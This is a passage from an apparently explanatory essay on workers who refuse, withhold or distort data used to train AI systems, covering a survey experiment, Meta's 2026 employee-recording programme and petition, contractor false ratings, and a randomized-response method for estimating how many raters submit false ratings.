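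This is stronger evidence than a survey about sabotage, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable and refusing meant giving up real money. Many participants earn extra income from surveys, and the 2025 version asked whether researchers could use their answers to train an AI that completes surveys. Like paid raters, those who agreed might be helping to replace a source of their own income.

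However, participants refused openly when asked for their data. A developer can see a refusal and look for data elsewhere, but may never notice a false rating. The video could also have made people more worried about privacy, which would have led some to refuse even if they saw no threat to their work. The researchers could separate these motives by guaranteeing some participants that nobody would use the data to automate surveys. If refusals fell back to about 25 percent, the threat to income would be the more likely explanation.

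### Meta's recording programme

Meta employees faced a similar choice on a much larger scale in April 2026, when the company installed software on their computers to record mouse movements, keystrokes and screen activity as training data for its AI systems. Many employees believed the data would train systems meant to replace them, according to Gans and Landry. Meta was cutting about 10 percent of its workforce at the time.

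More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional. By June, the company had scaled it back. The timing is consistent with employee resistance having changed what Meta collected, but the company may have had other reasons.

The petition is good evidence of motive because employees raised their objections with their employer during a round of job cuts, but it doesn't show that anyone worked differently while the software was running. One employee may have signed and carried on as usual, while another may have moved difficult conversations to a private phone without signing.

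Making such a programme optional would respect employees' wishes, but it could bias the data. Those who stayed in might be the people who felt most secure in their jobs or whose work was easiest to record. If the most experienced engineers opted out, Meta would have to check whether the system still performed well on the work they do.

Contractors are less able to object openly. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. Someone who expects to lose income by complaining may instead skip tasks or stop paying attention, as the contractor who spoke to Cox did. The same kind of discontent could therefore lead to open protest at Meta and quiet carelessness among contractors.

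### From admissions to estimates

Workers' accounts show that some people have a motive to distort or withhold training data, that many have the means, and that a few say they have done it, but not how many do it. People may hide misconduct that could cost them their job, while surveys that recruit volunteers or define sabotage broadly may exaggerate it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

A data company could get a better estimate by surveying a random sample of its raters in a way that protects them. Each rater would privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it landed heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they had ever knowingly submitted a false rating. A "yes" would not prove that a rater had done so, because about half the raters would have to give that answer anyway. If 55 percent said "yes", the company could estimate that about 10 percent had submitted a false rating. With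 1,000 raters, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Some raters might still lie, but they would have less reason to.

Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show how much the false ratings changed a model. Removing the people responsible may not undo any damage. Mercor told Cox that it removes contractors from their projects if they use AI, but the statement he quotes doesn't mention the ratings they had already submitted.
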